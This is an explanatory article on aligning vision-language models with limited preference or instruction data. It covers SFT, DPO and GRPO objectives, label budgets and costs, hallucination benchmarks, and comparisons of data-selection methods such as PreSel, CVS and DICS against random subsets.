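# Aligning vision-language models with little preference or instruction data

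## What aligning a vision-language model means and what counts as limited data

A vision-language model (VLM), also called a large vision-language model (LVLM) or multimodal large language model, is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. For example, a user can show it a chart and ask for the trend. Aligning a VLM means training it further, after it has learned from very large collections of images and text, so that it follows instructions, gives answers that match the image and refuses harmful requests. A central aim is to reduce hallucinations, which are statements that the image does not support, such as mentioning a dog when the photograph shows an empty street. In a separate sense, "alignment" means matching image and text embeddings, the vectors a network uses to represent a picture and its caption. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes,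 Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIP, a model that does this matching.

Alignment usually takes many examples, and few people can judge an answer about, say, a satellite image. Several research groups have therefore tried to align models with very little data, such as 1,400 answers that people corrected or, in one case, a single satellite image. Every such experiment starts from a model already trained on other labels, so how little data it uses depends on whether those labels count.

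### How developers build and train a VLM

Most VLMs have three parts. An image encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns them into vectors. A connector, usually a small network, converts those vectors into visual tokens, which have the same form as the text tokens (words or pieces of words) that a language model takes as input. The language model reads the visual and text tokens as a single sequence and writes the answer one token at a time. Qwen3-VL, Alibaba's family of open models, has this structure. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), its standard encoder has about 400 million parameters, its connector merges each two-by-two block of image features into one visual token, and its language models range from 2 to 235 billion parameters.

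The imbalance matters for hallucination because nearly all the parameters sit in a network that learned from text first and can write a plausible sentence about a kitchen without a picture of one. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers build these systems, links this reliance on language patterns to fluent answers that the image does not support.

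Developers usually take an existing vision encoder and language model and train a connector that maps between them, which, as Bordes and colleagues note, often costs less than training both from scratch. LLaVA, the model family used in many of the experiments with few labels, is a simple example. Its developers kept the encoder frozen and trained first the connector alone, then the connector and the language model together at a learning rate a hundred times lower. An and colleagues point out that a frozen encoder cannot adapt to the language task. If it misses a small object, later training on answers cannot recover it and can at best teach the model not to guess.

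Training has three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text that accompanies images, using captions, web pages, documents and books. For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen Team first trained only the connector, on 67 billion tokens, then all parts on roughly two trillion more, and finished with 100 billion tokens that emphasized long documents and videos. In instruction tuning, developers collect examples made of an image, a request and a good answer, and train the model to reproduce the answer. Qwen3-VL's set holds about 1.2 million examples, a third of them text only. In the last stage, people, other models or fixed rules compare or score the model's answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. *MM-RLHF* (2025) noted that most multimodal models of the time had stopped after instruction tuning.

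### What SFT, DPO and GRPO optimize

Write $x$ for the image and the request together, $y$ for an answer, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to that answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the method of instruction tuning, minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

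Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of examples, $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it, $|y|$ the number of tokens in the answer, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. The loss falls as the model gives each token of the example answer a higher probability. The loss does not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so training on it encourages false details in an example as much as true ones.

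Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same image and request $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. In the older method, developers first fit a reward model $r(x,y)$, a network that scores answers as a human judge would. They assume that a judge prefers $y_w$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward of the VLM's answers, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ that keeps the VLM close to the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of its starting point.

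Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. Their starting observation is that the penalized problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best model $\pi^*$ is the reference model with high-reward answers weighted up, and $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it runs over every possible answer. But solving the equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\, h^*(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$, where the log-ratio $h^*(x,y)$ is the logarithm of the answer's probability under $\pi^*$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The judge's preference depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same $x$. The $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is the loss of direct preference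 optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\,\in\,\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $|\mathcal{D}|$ is their number, and $h_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the log-ratio for the model in training. The log-ratio measures how far training has moved the probability of an answer from its starting value. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that DPO does learn a reward model, which is the VLM itself, contrary to a common misunderstanding.

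For a single pair with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss before training is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$, because the model equals its reference and both log-ratios are zero. If training raises the log-ratio of the chosen answer to +2 and lowers that of the rejected answer to −3, the quantity inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times (2 + 3) = 0.5$, and the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(0.5) = 0.474$. The chosen answer is then about seven times as probable as before, and the rejected answer about a twentieth as probable. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's gradient is weighted in proportion to how wrongly the model still orders the two answers, and here that weight drops from 0.5 to 0.38.

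The log-ratios affect the loss only through their gap of 5. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same loss of 0.474, even though the chosen answer would have become less probable than it was at the start. Because both answers in a pair share one image, a model can also lower the loss by learning which wording judges like and ignoring the image. An and colleagues report this as a known failure of plain DPO on VLMs and describe a variant, mDPO, that makes the preference depend explicitly on the image.

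Rafailov and colleagues propose sampling both answers in each preference pair from the reference model. Answers that the model being trained would itself produce with reasonable probability are called on-policy data. Public preference datasets often contain answers from other models. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on the chosen answers first, which brings the reference model closer to the data.

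Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) needs no pairs. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on language models for mathematics by the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each request the current model writes a group of $G$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_G$, each answer receives a reward $r_i$, and training compares each reward with the group's own average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

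Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s_r$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. The number $A_i$, called the advantage, is positive for answers better than the average and negative for worse ones. Every token of answer $i$ gets the same $A_i$. The model then maximizes

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}\Big\}\right]$$

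The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over requests and the groups of answers that the model sampled for them. The ratio $\rho_{i,t} = \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})\,/\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$ compares the probability of token $t$ in answer $i$ under the updated model with its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the version that generated the answer. The function clip limits this ratio to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$, so moving the ratio past that range in the direction of the token's advantage brings no further gain. The last term keeps the updated model close to the reference model. It is $D_{i,t} = u_{i,t} - \log u_{i,t} - 1$, where $u_{i,t} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})\,/\,\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$, and it is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and grows as those probabilities diverge. The constant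 $\beta$ again sets the strength of this term.

Suppose the model answers a question four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, which gives the right answer an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. (The standard deviation here is computed by dividing by the number of answers. Programs that divide by one less get +1.5 and −0.5, and the formula in *DeepSeekMath* doesn't specify which to use.) If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and only the pull toward the reference model affects training on that question.

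This matters for small datasets because a request that the model always or never solves adds to the dataset's size but teaches the model nothing. The Qwen Team removed such requests. For each question with images, it sampled 16 answers from an early version of its largest model and discarded the question if none were right. Then, for each model in training, it dropped questions with a pass rate above 90%, which with 16 answers means at least 15 right.

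### The label budget

An experiment's label budget is all the supervision it used, whether made by people or models. It consists of labels that people made for the experiment, labels that a stronger model made, datasets inherited from earlier work, and test labels used to choose a checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training). Headline label counts usually cover only the first or second of these.

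Inherited data is by far the largest part of what reported counts leave out. Anyone who adds 1,000 preference pairs to LLaVA-1.5 will report 1,000, but the starting model had already learned from a mixture of about 665,000 instruction examples. *LoopVL* (2026) reuses that mixture for about 3% of its 16.81 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning that follows uses 6 million tokens, roughly one for every 2,800 tokens of fine-tuning. Preference labels are also reused. *AMALIA-VL* (2026) trains a model for European Portuguese with DPO on automatically generated preferences and 100,000 samples from the preference set of InternVL3.5, another open model family.

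After a few such transfers, it becomes hard to tell who judged what. In *Learning What Matters*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) pooled about 414,000 preference samples from seven public datasets to train a reward model. Three of the datasets contain AI judgments, and the other four contain mainly judgments that people made or checked. The team then had three large VLMs compare each pair again and kept only the pairs, about 321,000, for which all three agreed with the original label, whether it came from a person or an AI.

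Pretraining data now includes labels too. For its pretraining data, the Qwen Team had an earlier Qwen model rewrite web captions and added more than 60 million school and university exercises, cleaned to remove wrong or incomplete answers. A current model may need few further examples because it has already seen so many in pretraining.

Test labels also count as data when a team uses them to choose a model, though they are easier to overlook. Suppose a team tests twenty checkpoints on the same 500 questions and reports the best score. It has used 500 labels to make that choice, and it has also inflated its result. If all twenty had a true accuracy of 60% and independent errors, the best would score about 64% by chance. Checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller, but many gains in this field are only a few points. A separate validation set avoids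 the problem but adds its own labels to the data budget.

The size of a dataset also depends on the unit counted. *RLHF-V* (2023), the best-known experiment with human corrections, reports 1,400 prompts, while *A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2023) lists 5,700 samples for the same project.

### What a label costs and what it teaches

A demonstration is a full answer that someone has to write for the model to imitate. It sets a target for every token, including many that the model would have produced anyway. A ranking records only which of two answers is better. Rafailov and colleagues observe that such relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. However, one choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information and does not show which sentence decided it.

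A correction falls between these in effort. In *RLHF-V*, annotators rewrote only the hallucinated segments of an answer, on average 2.65 segments in a 64-word answer. The original and corrected answers then form a preference pair that differs only where the model was wrong, so style and length cannot explain the preference. A checkable answer, such as a number or the name of a land-use class, is the shortest label and the most reusable, because a rule can score any number of attempts against it. Researchers call this score a verifiable reward. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 attempts per question. The method works only for questions with a definite answer, and a lucky guess earns full reward unless the rule also checks the reasoning.

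Published prices for preference labels are scattered and come mostly from work on text. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on reward models for text, took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per preference pair, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. A team of fewer than 20 produced 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares human and AI feedback on text summaries, estimated $0.67 for a human preference label and $0.06 for one from GPT-4 at the prices of the time. At these prices, LLaVA-RLHF's 10,000 human rankings would cost between $1,000 and $7,000, though annotators must also study each image, which could raise the cost.

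The available cost figures for images cover simpler tasks. *ACT as Human* (2025) puts the cost of a class label for a small photograph at about $0.08 from a person and $0.002 from GPT-4o. In *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of emotion understanding, one pairwise judgment cost about 60% of a full rating session, since annotators did not have to keep an absolute scale in mind. Neither figure is a good guide to the cost of correcting a long image description, the label that several of the smallest experiments depend on.

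Cheap machine labels also contain more errors. *MM-RLHF* employed more than 50 annotators and 8 experts because GPT-4o did significantly worse than human experts at comparing answers. On VL-RewardBench, which tests this skill, Chen and colleagues list GPT-4o at 65.8% and the small Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 31.9%, where random guessing would give 50%. Both models are now old. A newer one would make fewer mistakes, but its labels would still count toward the budget.

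### Which models the experiments use, and what their developers disclose

Most published experiments use small open models, chiefly LLaVA-1.5 and the smaller members of the Qwen-VL family. *Data-DPO* (August 2026), a study of data selection, still tests on LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model from 2023, and *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (October 2026) applies both SFT and GRPO to Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Researchers can download these models, retrain them on modest hardware and compare their results with those of earlier papers. But LLaVA-1.5 had no preference training and has a lot of room for improvement, so a thousand pairs that help it may do little for a model that has been through several rounds of alignment.

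Developers of open models only partly disclose how much preference data those rounds use. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* gives the size of the instruction set (1.2 million examples) and of the set for reasoning with verifiable rewards (about 30,000 queries across text and images). With 16 sampled answers per query, the second set yields about 480,000 scored attempts per model. Another round of reinforcement learning targets instruction following and human preference, covering helpfulness, factual accuracy and style. The report describes the rewards for this round, which come from fixed rules and from a judge model (Qwen2.5-VL-72B or Qwen3) that compares each answer with a reference, but it doesn't give the number of prompts, reference answers or judgments. This round is the closest to alignment, so the usual comparison between a few thousand labels and what industry uses lacks a firm industry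 figure.

### How the experiments measure success

The same few tests appear in nearly every paper. Two of them, Object HalBench and AMBER, compare the objects mentioned in the model's descriptions of photographs with a list that people made for each photograph.

| Test | Task | What the score counts | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench | Describe a photograph in detail | Share of answers with at least one absent object; share of all object mentions that are false | Lower |
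| AMBER (description part) | Describe a photograph | The same two rates, and coverage: the share of listed objects that the answer mentions | Lower rates, higher coverage |
| POPE | Answer yes or no: is there a certain object in the image? | Accuracy or F1, a measure that balances missed objects against false alarms | Higher |
| MMHal-Bench | Answer 96 open questions about images | GPT-4's grade from 0 to 6 against a human reference answer; the hallucination rate is the share of answers graded below 3 | Higher grade, lower rate |
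| General question answering (MMBench, GQA, TextVQA and others) | Answer questions about objects, text, charts or science | Accuracy | Higher |

Readers need to consider hallucination rate and coverage together. Suppose a photograph has eight listed objects. If a description names six of them and adds a fork that is not there, one in seven mentions is false and coverage is 75%. If another description correctly names only two objects, its hallucination rate is zero and its coverage is 25%. A model can therefore improve its hallucination rate by saying less, and readers cannot rule this out when a paper reports the rate alone.

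POPE has a different limitation, since a model may answer its yes-or-no questions well and still invent details in a long description, where nobody prompts it to check. Half of the questions have the answer yes, so a model that always agrees scores 50% accuracy. The hardest version asks about objects that often appear beside the ones in the picture, which catches models that guess from context. MMHal-Bench covers more kinds of error, including wrong counts, attributes and spatial relations, but its 96 questions leave wide error margins, and its grades depend on another model's judgment.

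The general tests show whether alignment has damaged other abilities. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023), which introduced LLaVA-RLHF and MMHal-Bench, gives an early example. Its models with 7 and 13 billion parameters scored 2.05 and 2.53 on MMHal-Bench's six-point scale. Preference training slightly lowered the smaller model's results on tests of general ability, while the larger model gained 3% on MMBench.

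## Small sets of instruction examples and how they are chosen

In *InstructionGPT-4*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned MiniGPT-4, an early VLM, on just 200 instruction examples. They chose these from the roughly 3,400 that MiniGPT-4's developers had used, based on quality scores that came partly from CLIP and partly from GPT models. Earlier research on text had given reason to expect so few examples to work. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. They proposed that a model acquires nearly all its abilities in pretraining, and that instruction tuning mostly brings these out by showing the model what form an answer should take.

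InstructionGPT-4 is now mainly of historical interest. *Filter Images First, Generate Instructions Later* (Safaei, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists its scores as 20.6 on TextVQA and 31.4 on MMBench, against 57.9 and 66.0 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which used 665,000 examples. The two models also differ in design and pretraining, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the number of examples. According to *CoIDO* (Yan, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), InstructionGPT-4's selection method also needed results on several downstream tasks as labels, so the figure of 200 examples understates the labeled data it required.

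The hypothesis has held up better than the model. Hong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DICS*, trained the base version of Qwen2-VL-7B, which had no instruction tuning, on 166,000 of LLaVA's examples. Its average score on 12 tests rose from 51.1 to 71.4, close to the 72.2 of Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. More than four fifths of the gain came from three tests: DocVQA, on scanned documents (from 4.8 to 92.3), InfoVQA, on infographics (0.8 to 74.5), and VizWiz, on photographs by blind people (1.9 to 42.3). On AI2D, a test of science diagrams, the untuned model already scored 79.3 and gained only two points. A model that can interpret diagrams that well can presumably read a scanned form too, so it more likely scored low on the three tests because they expect an answer of a few words and it wrote something else.

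LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose connector had been trained on 558,000 captions, scored only 24.6 on DocVQA after training on examples chosen in the same way. Instruction examples can bring out an ability only if the model acquired it in earlier training. Work on reasoning is consistent with this, since fine-tuning on 2,000 examples can match reinforcement learning on far more data. But few selection experiments since 2023 have used close to 200 examples. Most keep between about 9,000 and 170,000.

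### Saving computing and saving labels

A claim that 15% of the data is enough can mean a saving in computing alone or in labeling as well. Training on fewer existing examples saves only computing. Choosing images before anyone writes instructions for them also saves labeling. Most selection methods save no labeling, because they need the question and answer of every example before they can discard any.

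Safaei and colleagues compared ways of training on LLaVA's examples, where $C$ is the cost of producing all the instructions. Training on everything takes 76 GPU-hours plus $C$. Self-Filter (2024), which trains a scoring network together with the VLM on the whole set, takes more than that, at 84.5 GPU-hours plus $C$. PreSel, their own method, chooses images before their instructions are produced and takes 20 GPU-hours plus $0.15\,C$. A random 15% needs no selection step, so by the same figures it would take 11 GPU-hours plus $0.15\,C$.

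Even the savings in computing time can be small. Hong and colleagues took 14 hours on eight processors to select a quarter of LLaVA's examples and train on them, compared with 15 hours to train on the full set. This kind of selection is mainly worthwhile when several models reuse the chosen subset.

Dong, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *OnceSelect*, designed their method for such reuse. They group image-question pairs into 128 clusters and train a small classifier on the most typical members of each cluster to predict which cluster a pair belongs to. They then favor examples that the classifier assigns with low confidence, while avoiding near-duplicates. Training the classifier and selecting from LLaVA's examples took 0.68 GPU-hours, and the same classifier works on other datasets. Because the method uses images and questions but not answers, it might also save the cost of writing answers,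 though Dong and colleagues did not test this.

Some selection methods need extra labeled examples. ICONS (2024), by Wu, Xia and colleagues, uses validation examples from a set of target benchmarks to estimate how much each training example would help on those benchmarks. Yan and colleagues put the number of validation examples at about 15,000, or 2.2% of the training data. The headline size of the chosen subset doesn't include them.

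### How PreSel chooses images

PreSel starts from a pool of images sorted by task, such as general questions, text reading or captioning. It sets the number of images to take from each task and then picks them.

To set the numbers, Safaei and colleagues draw 5% of the images at random, obtain instructions for them and fine-tune the target model on these examples for one epoch. For each example they then measure how much the question $Q$ helps the model predict the answer $A$ to the image $I$:

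$$\text{IRS} = \frac{\mathcal{L}(A \mid Q, I)}{\mathcal{L}(A \mid I)}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the SFT loss per token of the answer, with the question in the numerator and without it in the denominator, and IRS stands for instruction relevance score. If the loss is 2.0 without the question and 0.8 with it, the score is 0.4. A request such as "Describe this image" adds little that the image does not already suggest, so its score is close to 1. A low average marks a task in which the question matters a great deal, and PreSel gives such tasks more of the budget. With $M$ tasks and an average score of $s_i$ for task $i$, the task's share is

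$$w_i = \frac{e^{-s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-s_j/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}$$

With ten tasks, $\tau$ is about 0.32, and a task with an average of 0.4 gets almost five times as many images as a task with an average of 0.9, regardless of their sizes in the pool. For LLaVA, this moved part of the budget from conversations and long descriptions, which make up almost a quarter of the data, to question sets such as GQA.

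To pick the images, the team converts each one into a vector with DINOv2, an image encoder, and groups each task's vectors into clusters of about 100. Each cluster gets a share of the task's budget proportional to its size. Within a cluster, the team takes the images with the highest average similarity to their five nearest neighbors, which favors typical images over odd ones. The images need instructions only after they have been selected. The final training set combines the random 5% with another 10% chosen this way.

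This experiment only simulated the label saving. LLaVA's instructions already existed, and the team ignored those for the images it had not chosen. The pool was also already sorted by task. Someone with new images would first have to decide what to ask about each one, and PreSel does not help with that.

### Average relative performance and the random baseline

Selection papers usually summarize their results as average relative performance (ARP). If $a_b$ is the score on test $b$ of the model trained on the subset, $f_b$ the score of the same model trained on all the data, and $B$ the number of tests, then

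$$\text{ARP} = \frac{100}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{a_b}{f_b}$$

Suppose training on all the data gives scores of 80, 60 and 20 on three tests, and training on a subset gives 68, 60 and 25. The ratios are 85%, 100% and 125%, so the ARP is their average, 103.3%. By this measure the subset looks better than the full data, even though the model lost 12 points on one test and gained only 5 on another. Tests with low scores have a large influence on ARP because a gain of a few points is a large percentage of a low score.

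**In tests by Safaei and colleagues, training on a random 15% of LLaVA's examples, about 93,000, kept 95.7% of the performance from training on all of them.** PreSel reached 97.9%, recovering about half of the loss. TypiClust, an older method that also uses only images, reached 96.8%. All six methods that used the whole pool's instructions did worse than random selection. COINCIDE (2024), which groups examples by the concepts and skills they involve, came closest with 95.5%, and Self-Filter was last with 88.8%.

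Safaei and colleagues suspect that these methods favor difficult examples and therefore choose a poor mix of tasks. One of them, IFD, took most of its examples from LLaVA's conversations and long descriptions, where a few examples are enough. An experiment by Yan and colleagues with their method, CoIDO, supports this explanation. CoIDO trains a small network to score examples for both difficulty and variety. When they trained the network for difficulty alone and dealt with variety only afterwards, the chosen subset reached 89.0%, well below the 95.1% of a random one. A random sample benefits from keeping the proportions of the original dataset, which LLaVA's developers had adjusted by hand.

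The ranking also depends on the goal, and the average is a poor guide for someone who mainly wants fewer hallucinations. On POPE, the only hallucination test in the PreSel comparison, Self-Filter had the best score of all the subsets, 87.0, although it was last on average. PreSel's lead over random choice shrank to half a point, 85.4 against 84.9. Training on the full data gave 87.5.

### What CVS and DICS score

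Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Question Really Matter?*, propose a score called conditional verdict shift (CVS). They give a finished VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the image and the answer from a training example and ask whether the answer is valid, once with the example's question and once without it. From the probabilities of "yes" and "no" they compute

$$\text{CVS}_{\text{yes}} = \log\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid I,Q,A)}{P(\text{yes}\mid I,A)}, \qquad \text{CVS}_{\text{no}} = \log\frac{P(\text{no}\mid I,Q,A)}{P(\text{no}\mid I,A)}$$

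They keep an example only if the question makes "yes" more likely and "no" less likely, which leaves about 60% of the pool. From these, they select the examples with the lowest $\text{CVS}_{\text{yes}}$. If the question raises the probability of "yes" from 0.60 to 0.75, the score is 0.22 and the example has a good chance of being selected. If the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.95, the score is 2.25 and the example has a poor chance. If it falls from 0.60 to 0.30, the example is excluded.

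Sun and colleagues reason that a question that lowers the model's confidence in an answer probably does not fit that answer, while one that raises it enormously suggests that language patterns alone determine the answer. Examples with a small positive shift should therefore require both the image and the question. On Vision-Flan, a set of 186,000 examples from almost 200 tasks, the score predicted usefulness. LLaVA-1.5-7B reached an ARP of 103.5% with the lowest-scoring 10% of examples, 95.3% with a random 10%, and 89.1% with the highest-scoring 10%.

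It is less clear whether CVS works for the stated reason. Among the published examples, a typical low-scoring answer is "The dog breed is a curly-coated retriever", and a typical high-scoring one is "Robot: blue team purple team." The answer about the dog makes sense without its question, and the one about the robot does not. The score may simply favor complete, self-explanatory answers, which could be good training data for other reasons. PreSel also follows the opposite logic, giving more weight to tasks in which the question helps the most. The two methods don't strictly contradict each other, because PreSel measures how predictable an answer is and CVS measures a judge's verdict on it, but researchers evidently haven't settled what makes an example useful.

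CVS also depends on which model does the judging. With the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, or with models from two other families, the result for 10% of Vision-Flan fell from 103.5% to between 96.2% and 96.7%, only about a point above random choice. At 15%, these other judges beat random choice by almost five points.

The 103.5% average hides large losses on some tests. The model trained on the subset reached only 73% of the full-data model's score on MME, a broad test of perception, and 83% on GQA, a test of reasoning about scenes. Large relative gains on DocVQA (from 15.8 to 21.2) and InfoVQA (from 15.5 to 21.7) made up for these losses. Without those two tests, the average over the other eleven would be 97.4%, still better than a random subset, at about 92%, but worse than the full data.

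DICS, the method of Hong and colleagues, rests on the idea that the image, question and answer of a good example should each help to predict the others. It uses two scores:

$$\text{VIC} = e^{\,\mathcal{L}(A\mid Q)\,-\,\mathcal{L}(A\mid Q,I)}, \qquad \text{RIC} = e^{\,\mathcal{L}(Q\mid I)\,-\,\mathcal{L}(Q\mid A,I)}$$

Visual information consistency (VIC) is high when the image makes the answer much easier to predict. It is low when the model can guess the answer from the question alone or when the answer describes something other than the image. If the loss drops from 1.6 to 1.0 when the model is given the image, VIC is $e^{0.6} = 1.82$. Response information consistency (RIC) is high when the answer makes the question easier to guess. A reply such as "This is an image" would fit almost any question, so its RIC is near 1. Both losses give words such as "the" and "of" a tenth of the normal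 weight.

Each example gets the lower of its two scores, so an answer closely tied to the image still scores low if it misses the question. To keep 25% of a dataset, the method takes the higher-scoring half and builds the subset from it by repeatedly adding the example least similar to those already chosen.

When Hong and colleagues swapped in an unrelated image, VIC fell for 89% of 1,000 examples. But when people rated 750 examples from 1 to 5, the average rating rose only from 2.6 in the low-scoring group to 3.2 in the high-scoring group, with a correlation of 0.27. The score thus catches gross errors well but ranks ordinary examples poorly. In training, a selected 25% of LLaVA's examples reached 101.4%, against 96.7% for a random quarter. Selecting by VIC alone reached 101.0%, so nearly all the benefit came from preferring examples that depend on their image.

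### When other teams repeat the tests

Evaluation details matter when gains are only two or three points. Wu and colleagues reported that their ICONS subset of 133,000 examples kept 98.6% of full performance. Yan and colleagues downloaded the same subset, trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on it and got 97.1%. Their own method, CoIDO, reached 98.2%, which is higher than their result for ICONS but lower than the one Wu and colleagues reported.

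Yan and colleagues had first checked their procedure against LLaVA's official results, and it reproduced them closely on all ten tests. They attribute the 1.5-point drop to prompts, model versions or processing steps that the ICONS paper did not fully disclose. This is plausible, but nobody has shown which was responsible. The drop is large compared with the 2.0-point gap that remains between ICONS and a random subset in the same comparison.

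Results for COINCIDE show the same problem across papers. On LLaVA's examples, it beats random choice by 2.3 points in Yan and colleagues' results, 1.3 in Dong and colleagues' and 0.2 in Hong and colleagues', but trails it by 0.2 in Safaei and colleagues'. The papers keep between 15% and 25% of the data and use different tests, which may explain the differences. The random baseline can also vary within a paper. Hong and colleagues report 96.7% for a randomly chosen quarter of the data in one place and 97.7% in another, because one AI2D score differs.

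ScalSelect (2026), by Wu, Mao and colleagues, has performed more consistently in other teams' tests. It uses the target model's representations of images and questions to find a subset that preserves the main structure of the dataset. With 15% of the data, it beat random choice by 1.9 points on LLaVA's examples in Dong and colleagues' tests, and by 2.8 points on Vision-Flan in Sun and colleagues' tests. A good selection method probably improves LLaVA-1.5-7B by two or three points over random choice.

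### Newer models and larger pools

LLaVA-1.5-7B learned comparatively little about images before its instruction tuning, so the choice of examples might matter less for a model with more pretraining. The table compares random and selected subsets of the same or nearly the same size. All figures are ARP in percent. The test sets differ between papers, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

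| Tested by | Model trained | Data and share kept | Random | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safaei and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5, 15% | 95.7 | 97.9 (PreSel) |
| Yan and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5, 20% | 95.1 | 98.2 (CoIDO) |
| Hong and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5, 25% | 96.7 | 101.4 (DICS) |
| Sun and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Vision-Flan, 10% | 95.3 | 103.5 (CVS) |
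| Sun and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | The Cauldron, 20% | 88.0 | 87.1 (CVS) |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-2B | Vision-Flan, 10% | 98.6 | 100.1 (CVS) |
| Hong and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5, 25% | 100.2 | 100.9 (DICS) |
| Dong and colleagues | InternVL3-8B | LLaVA-1.5, 15% | 97.1 | 99.9 (OnceSelect) |
| Dong and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-4B | LLaVA-1.5, 15% | 97.4 | 106.7 (OnceSelect) |
| Dong and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-1.5, 15% | 98.0 | 105.7 (OnceSelect) |

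On the two Qwen2-VL models, selection still does better, but by only 0.7 and 1.5 points. Qwen2-VL-7B did as well with a random quarter of LLaVA's examples as with the full set, as one would expect if the examples mostly teach the form of an answer. Qwen2-VL-2B kept 98.3% of its full-set performance with a random 5% of Vision-Flan, about 9,300 examples.

How much selection helps also depends on the dataset. The Cauldron combines 50 datasets, many with questions generated from templates. On 100,000 sampled examples, CVS tied with random selection when choosing 10% of them, fell behind at 20%, and led by less than a point at 30% and 50%. Sun and colleagues explain that the data's main fault is repetition, which their score does not detect.

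The results for Qwen3-VL seem to reverse the trend, with selected examples beating random ones by eight and nine points. However, Dong and colleagues started from versions that Alibaba had already instruction-tuned and aligned, and trained them again on examples from 2023. More than half of the 8-billion-parameter model's gain over full training comes from OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, where it scored 66.0 after training on the full data, 69.7 on a random subset and 85.8 on the selected one. Dong and colleagues give no scores for the models before this extra training, so we can't tell whether the selected examples taught the model to read better or just did less damage to a skill it already had.

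The largest selection experiment so far doesn't settle whether selection beats random choice at scale. Hong and colleagues assembled 6 million examples from public datasets and trained the pretrained InternVL3-8B on subsets chosen by DICS. With 15% of the pool, or 0.9 million examples, the model reached 99.3% of its full-pool performance. It reached 101.5% with 25% of the pool, 100.3% with 50%, and its best result, 103.1%, with 85%. The official InternVL3-8B-Instruct, trained on 21.7 million examples, scores 109.1% on the same scale.

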